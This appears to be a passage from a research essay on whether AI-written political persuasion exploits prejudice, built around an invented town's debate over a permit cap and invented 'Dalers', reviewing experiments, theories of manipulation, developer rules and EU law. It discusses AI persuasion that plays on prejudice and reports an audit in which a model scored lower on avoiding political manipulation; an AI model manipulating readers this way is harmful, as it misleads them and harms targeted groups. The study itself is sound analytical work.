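Argyle and colleagues also kept explicit group cues out of their messages. They cite earlier research in which political information generally persuaded people, but only when there was no strong signal of the sender's group. Those signals concern the sender, not the people the message is about, so the research doesn't show what effect a hostile passage would have, but it does suggest that feelings about groups can interfere with the effect of information. An experiment that omits such signals will tend to overstate how much information persuades people in an ordinary campaign.

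Another result fits the idea that policy opinions and feelings about people can change separately. The single messages on immigration moved participants closer to their opponents' position, but participants didn't come to see those opponents as more reasonable or more deserving of respect. Information had apparently changed their opinions without improving their feelings, though these were feelings about political opponents, not immigrants.

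### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the fourth view can accept that the averages might hide a prejudiced minority, but still argue that there is little sign of one. If appealing to people's existing hostility were an easy way to persuade them, AI should be good at strengthening opinions they already hold. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 people in which personalised conversations with GPT-4 were meant to either strengthen or weaken their attitudes. The conversations succeeded only in weakening them. Argyle and colleagues similarly found that the type of message that worked best differed little between people with different initial opinions.

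These are fair points, but people who already hold a strong opinion have less room to move further, and initial opinion is a poor measure of prejudice. Grouping residents by their opinion of the cap puts those who support it because they can't afford their rent together with those who support it because they dislike Dalers.

The defenders' other argument is practical. A claim that Dalers wreck flats would be relevant to housing policy if it were true, so even a hostile passage may work by informing people, however badly. Checking the claim is easier than measuring a town's prejudices, and worth doing no matter why people believe it. Google DeepMind's early correlation between othering and belief change, which the company has since corrected, gives no firm reason to start elsewhere. The defenders seem right about what to check first, but their view explains how the message works only if prejudiced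 residents are as willing as anyone else to drop the claim once somebody corrects it.

The case that AI persuades mainly by supplying information is also weaker for actions than for opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that information-dense conversations are less effective at producing political action. This matters for the licence route, because a resident might learn little from a hostile leaflet and still become more willing to sign a petition against the Dalers.

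The right facts can move people to act. In the last experiment of the debating study, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI that explained what a donation would achieve raised about 15 pence more per person than professional canvassers did. But giving to a children's charity is very different from signing a petition against an unpopular group.

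## Is appealing to a prejudice manipulation, or arguing from the listener's premises?

Persuaders usually start from something the listener already believes. A campaigner might urge a thrifty resident to oppose the permit cap because of what it would cost the town, and nobody would call that manipulation. Another might urge a resident who dislikes Dalers to support the cap because it would keep Dalers away. Both arguments draw a conclusion from something the resident already believes. So if the second campaigner is doing something wrong, starting from the resident's beliefs can't by itself be what makes it wrong.

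The Dalers message might be morally wrong because the belief it appeals to is probably false or unfair, because the campaigner may know that, or because it harms Dalers. Philosophers give these features different weight when they define manipulation, so they disagree about whether the message is manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, reviews the main definitions and finds problems with each.

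### Bypassing reason and hiding the influence

The familiar idea that manipulation bypasses reason is too narrow if taken literally. It covers hypnosis, and would cover subliminal advertising if it worked as people imagine. But it leaves out even guilt trips, because the target still thinks about what to do. It also leaves out the passage about the Dalers' character, because a resident reads it, understands it and draws a conclusion from it.

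If we counted any non-rational influence as manipulation, we would have to include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The definition would cover the hostile passage, but also a photograph of a family who can't find a flat.

A better version holds that manipulated people still reason, but that the manipulation makes them reason badly. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators exploit our capacity to act on reasons to undermine our efforts to respond to them properly. This fits the motive route well, because dislike of Dalers makes a resident less critical of weak rent figures. It fits the premise route less well. A resident who believes that Dalers wreck flats has, from their own point of view, a good reason to support the cap, and is responding to it correctly. They are responding badly only if we judge them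 by the reasons they actually have rather than the ones they think they have, so accounts of this kind need to specify which reasons matter.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions, in ways they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. By this definition, the message with the hostile passage may be less manipulative than the plain one, because the passage makes it obvious that the Dalers' character is supposed to count. Someone who reads only the rent figures may not notice that the figures convince them because they dislike Dalers. If the campaign group chose the figures with that in mind, its influence is hidden.

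The usual objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden is that people call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, though both are obvious to their targets. Some philosophers reply that it is the intention that must be hidden. Gregory Whitfield, for example, holds that manipulators use methods that make their intentions deniable. This fits the coded remark about the buses that arrive each spring well.

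### Faulty beliefs, and by whose standard

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if someone dwells on things that matter little to the choice. The hostile passage could lead readers to fall short in all three ways, by making a false claim about how Dalers live, stirring up undeserved contempt for them, and dwelling on damaged flats when the vote is about housing supply.

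This definition is harder to apply when the reader already endorses the prejudice, because a message can't give someone a belief they already have. It might strengthen the belief or lead to another false one, such as that the cap will bring rents down. But a message that only reminds the resident of their opinion and draws a valid conclusion from it leaves their thinking about as faulty as it was before. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition fits this case better because it includes playing on a supposed weakness of the target, which can exist before the message arrives. We would then have to show that prejudice is a weakness, like a gambler's compulsion, when the resident will call it an opinion.

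Philosophers also disagree about whose standards determine what is faulty. Noggle, in 1996, and Claudia Mills use the persuader's. Mills describes a manipulator as someone who offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, knowing that they are bad. On this view, a campaigner who sincerely despises Dalers doesn't manipulate anyone by saying so, but a cynical colleague who prints the same words does. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, which treats the two campaigners alike.

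The persuader's standard is hard to apply to a language model, because it is unclear whether a model believes anything about Dalers. The campaign group has beliefs, but it may have asked only for a persuasive leaflet. It may help to use Michael Klenk's definition of manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which someone uses a method of influence without caring whether it shows the target any real reasons. People arguably fit that description if they set up a system to send whichever reply it predicts will shift opinion most, with no other check.

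Anne Barnhill's definition resembles Noggle's but adds that the resulting faults are typically, or in the circumstances probably, against the target's own interest. Suppose the cap does lower rents. A resident who voted for it out of contempt benefits, while the Dalers lose their permits. Under Barnhill's definition, the message may then not count as manipulation, even though the harm to Dalers is the main complaint against it. It may still count if being misled about one's neighbours is typically bad for people, even when they happen to benefit. If Dalers have little effect on rents, the resident has backed a useless policy, and the message looks more like manipulation.

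The table shows how these accounts apply to a resident who openly believes that Dalers are bad tenants and reads the hostile passage, on the assumption that the passage is in fact unfair.

| Account | Is it manipulation if the campaigner believes the passage? | Is it manipulation if the campaigner knows it is unfair? |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | No |
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | No | Yes, because the resident doesn't know about the deception |
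| Faulty mental state by the persuader's standard (Noggle in 1996) | No | Yes, if it makes the resident's thinking worse |
| Faulty mental state by an objective standard (Hanna) | Yes, if it makes the resident's thinking worse | Yes, if it makes the resident's thinking worse |
| Faulty mental state against self-interest (Barnhill) | Only if such faults typically or probably harm the resident | Only if such faults typically or probably harm the resident |

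An experiment on readers, such as the moderation test, can't distinguish between the two columns, because residents see the same words whatever the campaigner believes. Barnhill has since suggested that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature people object to and asking whether it is really objectionable. That seems the right approach here, since the Dalers can complain that the passage is unfair to them whichever row of the table is correct.

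### Arguing from someone else's values

Moral reframing, which connects a policy to values its opponents hold, is a more respectable way to argue from the listener's premises. In experiments Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published in 2015, conservatives became more supportive of same-sex marriage after reading an argument that described gay couples as patriotic Americans. Someone could make that argument without caring much about patriotism.

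Keith Dowding's conditions for fair persuasion in a democracy forbid persuaders to appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. This rules out the cynical campaigner, but also someone who borrows a value in good faith to explain a policy to people unlike themselves. It would still allow a campaigner who sincerely hates Dalers to appeal to hatred. Sincerity therefore seems a poor way to distinguish moral reframing from exploiting prejudice.

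Looking at the borrowed premise is more useful. Patriotism is a value that people can hold without being wrong about anyone. The belief that Dalers wreck flats is a claim about particular people, who would suffer for it, and evidence could disprove it. Some premises fall in between. "The town should look after its own" could express an ordinary loyalty, which a campaigner might use to argue for spending more on local housing. It could also mean that Dalers will never belong, however long they work there.

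In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether messages persuade better when they use the language and beliefs of the reader's own party. They recruited 4,955 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, and chose three polarised issues: vaccine mandates, whether US elections are rigged, and deporting illegal immigrants. They told GPT-4 to write as a partisan Democrat or Republican, using arguments such a person would find persuasive but without naming a party. Other messages came from GPT-4 without a role, or from political consultants. Each participant read one message on each issue, except for a control group, which read none.

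Writing messages in the voice of the reader's own party made no significant difference overall. Compared with the other party's voice, it added 1.7 points out of 100 when messages argued for a position and 0.6 when they argued against one. It did help messages claiming that elections are rigged (by 4.3 points) and messages opposing vaccine mandates (by 3.7). On deportation, the closest issue to the permit cap, it made no clear difference in either direction.

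This is only weak evidence about prejudice. Participants identified the party GPT-4 was imitating just 46 percent of the time, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the model may have misjudged what partisans believe or relied on stereotypes. A message in a party's voice also mixes values with factual claims and perhaps hostility towards some groups, and the experiment didn't separate their effects.

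The role-playing model also beat the consultants by 4.9 points when both argued for deportation. All eight consultants were Democrats, so they may have been worse at arguing for something they disliked. If so, people's convictions somewhat limit how well they argue from premises they reject, and a language model may not have that limit.

### Propaganda and dogwhistles

In *How Propaganda Works* (2015), the philosopher Jason Stanley examines what persuasion does to public debate. In his account, one kind of propaganda is presented as serving a worthy ideal but works against it. It need not be false, and the speaker may be sincere. It works because of flawed ideology, meaning beliefs so tied to people's interests or identity that evidence hardly changes them.

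A leaflet promising "fair rents for everyone who lives here" would be an example if the policy it promoted pushed out the Dalers, who live there for part of every year. Residents who don't think of Dalers as living in the town wouldn't notice the contradiction. On several of the earlier accounts, a reader's sincere belief made it harder to call a message manipulative, but for Stanley, such a belief can make the propaganda effective. An openly hostile leaflet that appeals to no ideal would not be propaganda of this kind.

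Dogwhistles are coded remarks that affect some listeners in ways others may not notice. The philosopher of language Jennifer Saul distinguishes overt dogwhistles, which the speaker wants part of the audience to decode, from covert ones, which work on people who don't realise what is happening. The remark about the spring buses could be either. One resident may think "he means the Dalers" and approve. Another may start to worry that the cap is too loose without thinking of Dalers. On the hidden-influence account, the remark's effect on the second resident would count as manipulation, but its effect on the first would not, because the first resident understands the code. In the first case, the code hides the message from journalists and the Dalers.

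Saul also describes "figleaves", remarks that provide just enough cover for something that would otherwise look racist. A campaigner might add that some Dalers are excellent tenants. The remark may not persuade anyone about housing, but it makes supporting the cap seem acceptable to residents.

### Would the message survive being explained?

Alan Strudler has suggested that influence is manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of how it works. This leads to a disclosure test, in which researchers openly describe a message's method and check whether the message still persuades people. For example, they could add a note to the leaflet saying that the campaign included the passage because people who dislike Dalers find it persuasive. If the passage then stops working, its effect probably depended partly on readers not knowing why it was included.

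The test should be good at detecting covert dogwhistles. It should also detect some uses of the licence route, since an excuse is less useful once everybody knows it is one. But it works badly on residents who aren't ashamed of disliking Dalers. They could agree with the note and still vote for the cap, as the experiments with openly hostile racial appeals suggest some would. So passing the disclosure test shows that an influence doesn't depend on secrecy, but doesn't show that it is fair.

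Honest messages can fail the test too, because readers reminded that a message is meant to persuade them may discount its good evidence along with its bad. Researchers could allow for this by adding a similar note to the plain message, saying that the campaign chose the rent figures because renters find them persuasive. If the notes weakened the hostile passage much more than the figures, general suspicion of campaigners would be a less likely explanation.

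Under a stricter version, the campaign group would have to be willing to describe its method to everyone affected, including the Dalers. The result would still depend on shame, but the campaigners' rather than the readers'.

### What developers' rules cover

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026 version) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It describes manipulation as influencing people through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotions or self-interest only in ways that are "accurate and relevant". It must not use techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses or biases", or create false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. If Claude were talking to a resident on its own behalf, these rules would cover the misleading figure about damaged flats. They would probably cover the hostile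 passage too, though "biases" may mean errors in reasoning more than prejudice against a group.

But the campaign group wants a leaflet, and Anthropic applies its honesty rules only to what Claude sincerely asserts, which excludes a persuasive essay that a user requests. This makes sense, since a speechwriter isn't lying when they draft a speech for someone else. Whether Claude should write the leaflet depends on separate rules about harm, under which Claude weighs how likely, severe and widespread the damage would be. It also considers values such as political freedom, equal treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups. Claude therefore has to judge the harm to Dalers, and the definition of manipulation provides little help with that.

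OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) commits OpenAI not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", or for undermining human autonomy. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that commitments of this kind are unchanged. One of the values is facilitating human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

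The word "exclusion" could cover harm to Dalers even when no reader is misled. But people may lawfully argue for a permit cap, and a ban on helping them do so would restrict ordinary politics. An earlier version of the Spec had a more specific rule, which Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists as not facilitating "the targeted manipulation of political views". A rule about targeting would apply most naturally if the campaign sent the hostile passage only to residents it knew disliked Dalers, and less clearly if the passage appeared in a leaflet for the whole town.

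Written rules also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 an average of 79 percent for following the company's rules, but a lower score for avoiding political manipulation. Both the model and the rules have since been replaced, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

### Could EU law apply?

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act contains two relevant bans, in force since February 2025. Article 5(1)(b) covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Disliking Dalers isn't one of these vulnerabilities. A message might exploit a prejudice and a listed vulnerability together, for example by telling poor residents facing eviction that Dalers have taken their homes, but the relevant vulnerability would then be the residents' poverty. The Act's preamble gives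 ethnic and religious minorities as examples of people whose situation may make them vulnerable, so the ban could protect Dalers from a system that exploits their own vulnerability.

Article 5(1)(a) is more likely to apply, because it doesn't depend on a list of vulnerabilities. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Article 5 requires significant harm, actual or likely, but that harm can fall on another person or group, so harm to Dalers could count.

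The other conditions would be hard to meet. A resident who would have voted for the cap anyway hasn't made a different decision. One who read an openly hostile passage and agreed with it may not have had their ability to decide impaired. A court would also have to accept that Dalers suffered significant harm from the technique, when the immediate cause was a lawful vote. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines, which aren't binding, leave lawful persuasion outside the ban. Article 5(1)(a) therefore seems more likely to cover a chatbot that secretly plays on residents' prejudices, or lies to them about Dalers, than one that openly tells willing listeners what they already think. (National laws against inciting hatred may apply to a hostile message whoever or whatever wrote it.)

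The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses developers rather than campaigners, and its safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Developers who sign that chapter agree to assess the risk of "harmful manipulation", which includes distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The code mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics, such as ethnicity. This most naturally means the characteristics of the people being exploited, and a resident's dislike of Dalers isn't a protected characteristic. But the wider definition has no list of vulnerabilities, so a developer could test for exploiting prejudice under it. It would easily cover a model's ability to find and use whatever prejudice each of a million voters holds, though a leaflet in one town would be too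 small to matter.

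## Can prejudice be told apart from different prior beliefs?

All these definitions and rules assume that someone can tell when prejudice causes a reader's response. The moderation test depends on whether residents who dislike Dalers respond more strongly than others. But the two groups probably also believe different things about Dalers, and people who start from different beliefs can respond differently to the same evidence without making a mistake. This is the main objection to treating an unequal response as a sign of bias.

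### What Bayes' rule allows

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose three residents read an inspection report with a likelihood ratio of three for the claim that Dalers damage flats more often than other tenants do.

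| Resident | Belief before | Odds before | Odds after | Belief after | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 10% | 1 to 9 | 3 to 9 | 25% | 15 points |
| Undecided | 50% | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 25 points |
| Convinced | 90% | 9 to 1 | 27 to 1 | about 96% | about 6 points |

Both residents tripled their odds, as they should have, but measured in points the undecided one looks gullible and the convinced one looks stubborn. Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing odds, but only for beliefs in factual claims. A resident's support for the cap, at 60 out of 100, isn't a probability, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine how far it should move.

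In this example the convinced resident moves least. But once we take trust into account, different starting beliefs can also explain a result in which the most hostile residents move furthest.

Suppose residents think there is a 50 percent chance that the campaign group checks its facts and is always right, and a 50 percent chance that its claims are no more accurate than a coin toss. In its leaflet, the group claims that Dalers damage flats more often than other tenants. The convinced resident finds this plausible and now puts the chance that the group is reliable at 64 percent. The doubtful resident finds it implausible and puts the chance at 17 percent. The group then claims that the cap would lower rents, which both residents had thought 50 percent likely. The convinced resident now thinks it 82 percent likely, and the doubtful resident 58 percent.

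Without the passage about Dalers, both residents would have reached 75 percent. The passage therefore left one resident 7 points higher and the other 17 points lower, which is the pattern the moderation test is designed to detect. Yet both followed Bayes' rule throughout, and neither believed anything because they wanted to. Lilley and Wheaton (2024) argue that it can be rational to discard information that is far from what one already believes, because it seems less plausible.

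### Why many experiments can't decide

A typical experiment on motivated reasoning gives people information that either suits their political side or doesn't, and finds that they judge it more favorably when it does. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the standard designs often can't show what caused the difference. Information that suits someone's side usually also fits what they already believe, so even random assignment doesn't show whether they favor it because they want it to be true or because they find it plausible.

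In *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), the same researchers add that many experiments ask people to judge a piece of information but never ask what they believe afterwards. People's judgments of information don't always match its effect on their beliefs. In an experiment by the cognitive scientist Seana Coulson and colleagues, participants rated political arguments according to their existing beliefs, which looks like motivated reasoning, but their beliefs then changed roughly as Bayes' rule would predict. The ratings that Yousefi and colleagues collected therefore don't show that anti-immigrant arguments had more influence on hostile readers.

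The political scientist Andrew Little has taken the objection further. A landlord may think badly of Dalers because two of them wrecked his flats, while a neighbour thinks equally badly of them because she wants to. Both will find a critical report convincing. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, point out that knowing what someone believed before and after reading the report isn't enough to tell the two cases apart. Researchers would also have to know how likely that person thought such a report would be if its claim were true, and how likely if it were false.

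Asking people how much they trust the source doesn't separate prejudice from different prior beliefs either. Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* presents a formal model in which a person who wants to reach one conclusion may also distort other beliefs that bear on it. For example, someone who wants to think well of a politician may decide that a critical newspaper is biased. The doubtful resident could distrust the campaign group for innocent reasons or because of a conclusion they want to reach, and their trust rating would be the same in both cases.

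Lilley and Wheaton's experiment uses each person's own reasoning as the benchmark. According to Little and Nunnari, they compared how people updated their beliefs when told that a piece of information was a fact and when asked to consider it as a hypothetical. People have less reason to resist unwelcome information when it is hypothetical. Participants updated less when the information was real, particularly when it was unfavourable.

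Little and Nunnari instead varied the order of information, which should make no difference to a Bayesian's final belief. Some participants learned which party's politicians supported a real American ballot proposition before they read reasons for or against it, and others learned this afterwards. If party loyalty affected how participants read the reasons, the endorsement should have mattered more when it came first. It didn't, although endorsements from people's own party had more than twice the influence of a favourable reason.

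In a second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. Participants who learned their side only after reading the information were about 7 percent likelier to plan a yes vote when their task was to defend the proposition than when it was to attack it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 percent. Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning about politics is rarer than people think and may arise mainly when people are arguing.

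Researchers could use the same method in the town, by telling residents that the permits belong to Dalers either before or after they read the housing figures. If dislike affects how residents read the figures, it should have a larger effect when they know about the Dalers first. (Order can matter for other reasons, though, since people remember vague information better when they already know what it is about.)

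The second experiment also complicates the study of chatbots. A chatbot that invites a resident to make the case for the cap may put them in an argumentative frame of mind and so lead them to reason in a biased way, even if they don't dislike anyone. Researchers can't assign people a dislike of Dalers the way they can assign them a side to argue. In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola notes that most scholars now think a successful test has to manipulate the motive itself, and argues that nobody has yet done so cleanly.

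### Messages that contain no information

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, found a way round part of the problem by giving people messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing about the source. One of his questions concerned Germany, which took in nearly a million Syrians between 2015 and 2017. Participants learned that the country had 224 violent crimes per 100,000 people in 2014 and had to estimate the figure for 2017. The experiment then went as follows:

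1. The participant gives a number that they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. This is the median of their belief.
2. A computer picks one of two sources at random. "True News" is always right and "Fake News" is always wrong, but the participant doesn't know which one it has picked.
3. The source tells the participant that the answer is greater than their number, or that it is less.
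4. The participant rates the chance that the message came from True News, from 0 to 10 out of 10, and has a better chance of a $10 bonus if the rating is accurate.

Suppose someone answers 240 and the message says the true figure is greater. By their own account, there was a 50 percent chance that the figure was above 240, in which case True News would have sent this message, and a 50 percent chance that it was below, in which case Fake News would have sent it. The message is equally likely from either source, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the participant's trust shouldn't change. The same is true if the message says the figure is less. This holds whether the participant first answered 200 or 400, because the message refers to their own number.

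Thaler represents motivated reasoning by adding a term to Bayes' rule. For these messages, it reduces to:

log odds of True News after the message = log odds before + φ × (appeal of the message being true − appeal of its being false)

For a Bayesian, φ is zero. If φ is greater than zero, people trust the source more when it tells them what they want to hear.

Thaler ran the experiment online in 2018 with 987 Americans who passed his attention checks, and analysed the 897 who preferred one party to the other. On nine politicised questions, they thought a message that suited their party was 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than one that didn't. By a rough calculation from his log-odds results, they responded as if the likelihood ratio for messages that suited their party was about 1.6 times the ratio for those that didn't, when the two should have been equal. On neutral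 questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, their trust in the messages was between these two levels.

The effect was clear on eight of the nine questions, including the two closest to the Dalers' case. On the German question, Republicans guessed 288 on average and Democrats 239, while the true figure was 228. The other question was about an experiment in which researchers sent employers invented CVs. Applicants with white-sounding names got a call back 9.65 percent of the time, and participants estimated the figure for equally qualified applicants with black-sounding names. Republicans guessed 12.3 percent on average and Democrats 8.1 percent, while the true figure was 6.45 percent.

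When Thaler repeated the study a year later with 1,050 new participants, the effect appeared again on both of these questions. It was smaller overall, at about 7 points on questions with unchanged wording and 3.5 on the other political questions. It wasn't statistically significant for the questions on gender, crime under President Obama, or political bias in the media.

This is good evidence that motives affect whom people believe, even on questions about refugees and race. But Thaler sorted people by party and didn't measure how they felt about refugees or black Americans. A Republican who trusts the message that violent crime rose further may dislike Syrians, or may want their party to have been right about refugee policy. Democrats also favoured messages they wanted to be true, and hostility towards refugees wouldn't explain that. The design also can't separate how strongly people want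 a conclusion from how easily their wishes sway them.

### Adapting the design to a chatbot

Thaler suggests that researchers can use the design with almost any factual question with a numerical answer. To use it on the Dalers, they would first measure residents' feelings towards Dalers in a separate survey. Some time later, a chatbot would ask residents how many of the 100 damaged flats housed Dalers, and explain how to give a median. It would then tell each of them that the true number was higher or lower than their answer. Residents would know that the chatbot had an accurate mode and an inaccurate mode, and would rate the chance that it was in the accurate one.

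Residents who dislike Dalers might put this chance at 60 percent when the chatbot says "higher" and 48 percent when it says "lower", while other residents say 54 percent both times. Different beliefs about Dalers can't explain the 12-point gap, because the chatbot compared the answer with each resident's own estimate. A question about something neutral, such as the number of lamp posts in the town, would show whether these residents tend to believe "higher" more readily than "lower" on any topic.

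To test a persuasive message, researchers could show a random half of the residents the hostile passage first. Those residents should state their median after reading it, so that the median reflects whatever they learned from the passage. If the gap grew from 12 points to 20 among those who dislike Dalers, the passage would have strengthened their motive as well as giving them information.

A chatbot would have to give its verdict in fixed words, without an argument. If it added an argument, that would be evidence, and residents could again differ over it for reasons unrelated to prejudice. This restriction makes the test much more artificial than an ordinary conversation, a drawback that Little and Nunnari see in all designs of this kind. The test would also involve telling some residents falsehoods about their neighbours. Thaler made participants look at the correct answers before they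 could finish and collect their payment, and a study of the Dalers should do at least that.

Even a clear result would show only that a motive had some influence, not how much of a leaflet's effect on support for the cap came from that motive.

### Changing a view or voicing it

The licence route could also explain an unequal response, since residents who already disliked Dalers may feel freer to say so. The experiments in *Justifying Dissent* distinguish this effect from persuasion.

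In the one on immigration, Bursztyn and colleagues showed Republicans and independents a 30-second clip in which the Fox News presenter Tucker Carlson argued that illegal immigrants commit far more violent crime than citizens. They then invited viewers to join a campaign to deport all illegal Mexican immigrants at once. The 508 who joined could schedule a tweet that announced this and linked to the clip. For a random half, the tweet suggested that they had come across the clip before joining the campaign. For the rest, it suggested that they had come across it afterwards, so it couldn't have been their reason. (The researchers made sure that none of the tweets ever appeared.)

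Among participants whose tweet gave them the excuse, 64 percent agreed to post it, compared with 47 percent of the others. Everyone had watched the same clip and already joined the campaign, so the clip's persuasiveness can't explain the difference. A separate experiment found only mixed evidence that the clip changed people's private opinions.

The excuse had some effect on observers too. Among 1,082 Democrats and independents, 80 percent denied a bonus to someone who had posted the tweet without the excuse, compared with 74 percent when the tweet included it. The excuse also raised the share who guessed that the person had given money to help migrant children from 8.5 to 13.4 percent. Most observers still disapproved, but apparently even a small reduction in expected disapproval can lead people to express their views publicly.

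In the theory behind these experiments, an argument can give prejudiced people cover without changing average opinion. If it convinces some people and puts off as many others, observers can no longer be sure why any one person supports the cause. In *Disguising prejudice*, Bursztyn and colleagues had described how prejudiced people then blend in with unprejudiced people whom the argument has persuaded. An AI leaflet that won over a few fair-minded residents could therefore help many hostile ones speak up. A survey that found no average change in opinion would miss this.

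Researchers could measure the leaflet's persuasive effect and its value as an excuse by asking residents to sign a public petition for the cap. One group would not see the leaflet. A second would read it and get a petition that doesn't mention it. A third would read it and get a petition saying that signatories had read it. Suppose 30, 36 and 48 percent signed, respectively. The persuasive effect would be about 6 percentage points and the value as an excuse about 12. Researchers could then compare both figures between residents who dislike Dalers and those who don't.

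Some of the 6 points might still come from a more private kind of licence, if the leaflet let residents admit a prejudice to themselves. Bursztyn and colleagues deliberately kept this effect constant by studying only people who had privately agreed with the tweet, so their results can't show how large it is.

Thaler's design is less exposed to the problem because participants who answered just to show their loyalties would have lost money. About half of the participants also gave a second estimate after the message, and these estimates moved more often in the direction that suited their party. Someone who only wanted to make a political statement could have done so with the first estimate and would have had no reason to move further in that direction.

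### Where the prior belief came from

The Bayesian objection takes a resident's starting belief as given. But prejudice may be the reason the resident is 90 percent sure that Dalers damage flats.

Suppose she began 50 percent sure that Dalers damage flats, and over the years heard five bad stories and five good ones about them as tenants. Each bad story should have doubled the odds and each good one should have halved them, leaving her at 50 percent. But she found fault with the good stories and divided the odds by only 1.3 each time. After all ten stories, her odds are almost 9 to 1, or about 90 percent. She then reads the inspection report and triples the odds, as Bayes' rule requires. An experiment that began on the day of the report would detect no error in her reasoning.

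Thaler's results suggest that this happens. Fake News always pushed people further in the direction in which they were already wrong. Participants trusted it 6 percentage points more than True News on the political questions, but not on the neutral ones. Their existing mistakes therefore seem to have matched what they wished were true, as they would if similar wishes had helped to cause the mistakes. How far each person favoured pro-Republican messages explained 13 percent of the variation in beliefs, while age, gender, race, education, income, religion and the politics of their state together explained 7 percent. This leaves most of the variation to other causes, such as what people had read or been taught.

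Analysts of the moderation test can adjust for what residents believed about Dalers beforehand, to compare people with the same beliefs but different feelings. But if dislike produced those beliefs, the adjustment removes part of the influence they are trying to measure. If they don't adjust, they will count the unlucky landlord's experience as prejudice. They should therefore report both results. If the passage moves hostile residents more than others before the adjustment but not after it, any prejudice is probably working as a premise. If the difference remains after the adjustment, a motive or a wish for licence becomes more likely. Neither result shows how the residents came by their beliefs.

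Responses to strong contrary evidence might reveal a little more. Suppose a resident is 90 percent sure that Dalers are worse tenants than others, then reads a study whose results would be 27 times more likely if they were no worse than if they were. The resident's odds should fall from 9:1 to 1:3, which means being 25 percent sure. A resident who accepts that the study is sound but stays near 90 percent is not relying on evidence alone. One who calls the study worthless may be protecting a prejudice, or may have good reasons to distrust whoever carried it out.

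## How can the effect of hostile content be isolated?

However residents formed their beliefs about Dalers, researchers can find out what a hostile passage adds to a message by editing the message and running the experiment on each version. They can cut the hostile passage, cut the evidence, or replace the Dalers' name with another group's.

### Cutting the passage and cutting the evidence

Suppose the full message raises support for the cap by 14 points among residents who dislike Dalers and by 4 points among the rest, compared with a text on an unrelated subject. When researchers cut the hostile passage, the remaining rent figures raise support by 6 points in both groups. The passage therefore accounts for 8 of the 14 points among residents who dislike Dalers, and it lowers support by 2 points among the rest.

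Cutting the figures instead shows what the passage does alone. The results (all invented) might look like this:

| Version | Shift among residents who dislike Dalers | Shift among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Rent figures only | +6 | +6 |
| Hostile passage only | +3 | −2 |
| Both | +14 | +4 |

If the two parts worked separately, their effects would add up to 9 points among residents who dislike Dalers, but together they produce 14, so the combination adds 5. The passage may make these readers want to accept the figures without much scrutiny, or the figures may make them feel justified in acting on hostility that the passage stirred up. The argument may also need both parts to work. In that case, the combination should have an extra effect on the other residents too, unless they don't believe the passage.

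Cutting the passage also makes the message shorter and less vivid, and removes a factual claim about damaged flats. Researchers can control for length by replacing the passage with a neutral one. To separate the effect of the claim from that of the contempt, they could add a version that describes the damage in the neutral tone of an inspection report. If that version added 6 of the 8 points, the contempt would account for only 2, though prejudice might still explain why these residents believed the claim.

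A language model asked to remove the hostility might also soften the rent figures, so somebody has to check the edits. Summarising the core argument of each version, as Argyle and colleagues did, would catch the larger changes. Researchers should also edit several dozen messages, because a result from one leaflet may depend on an unusually clumsy or clever sentence.

### Swapping the group

A hostile passage might win support because readers enjoy an attack on anybody. To test this, researchers could write the same message about Norlings, an invented group of workers from another region whom residents like. If the passage raised support by 8 points when it attacked Dalers but by only 1 point when it attacked Norlings, its effect would depend mostly on which group it attacked.

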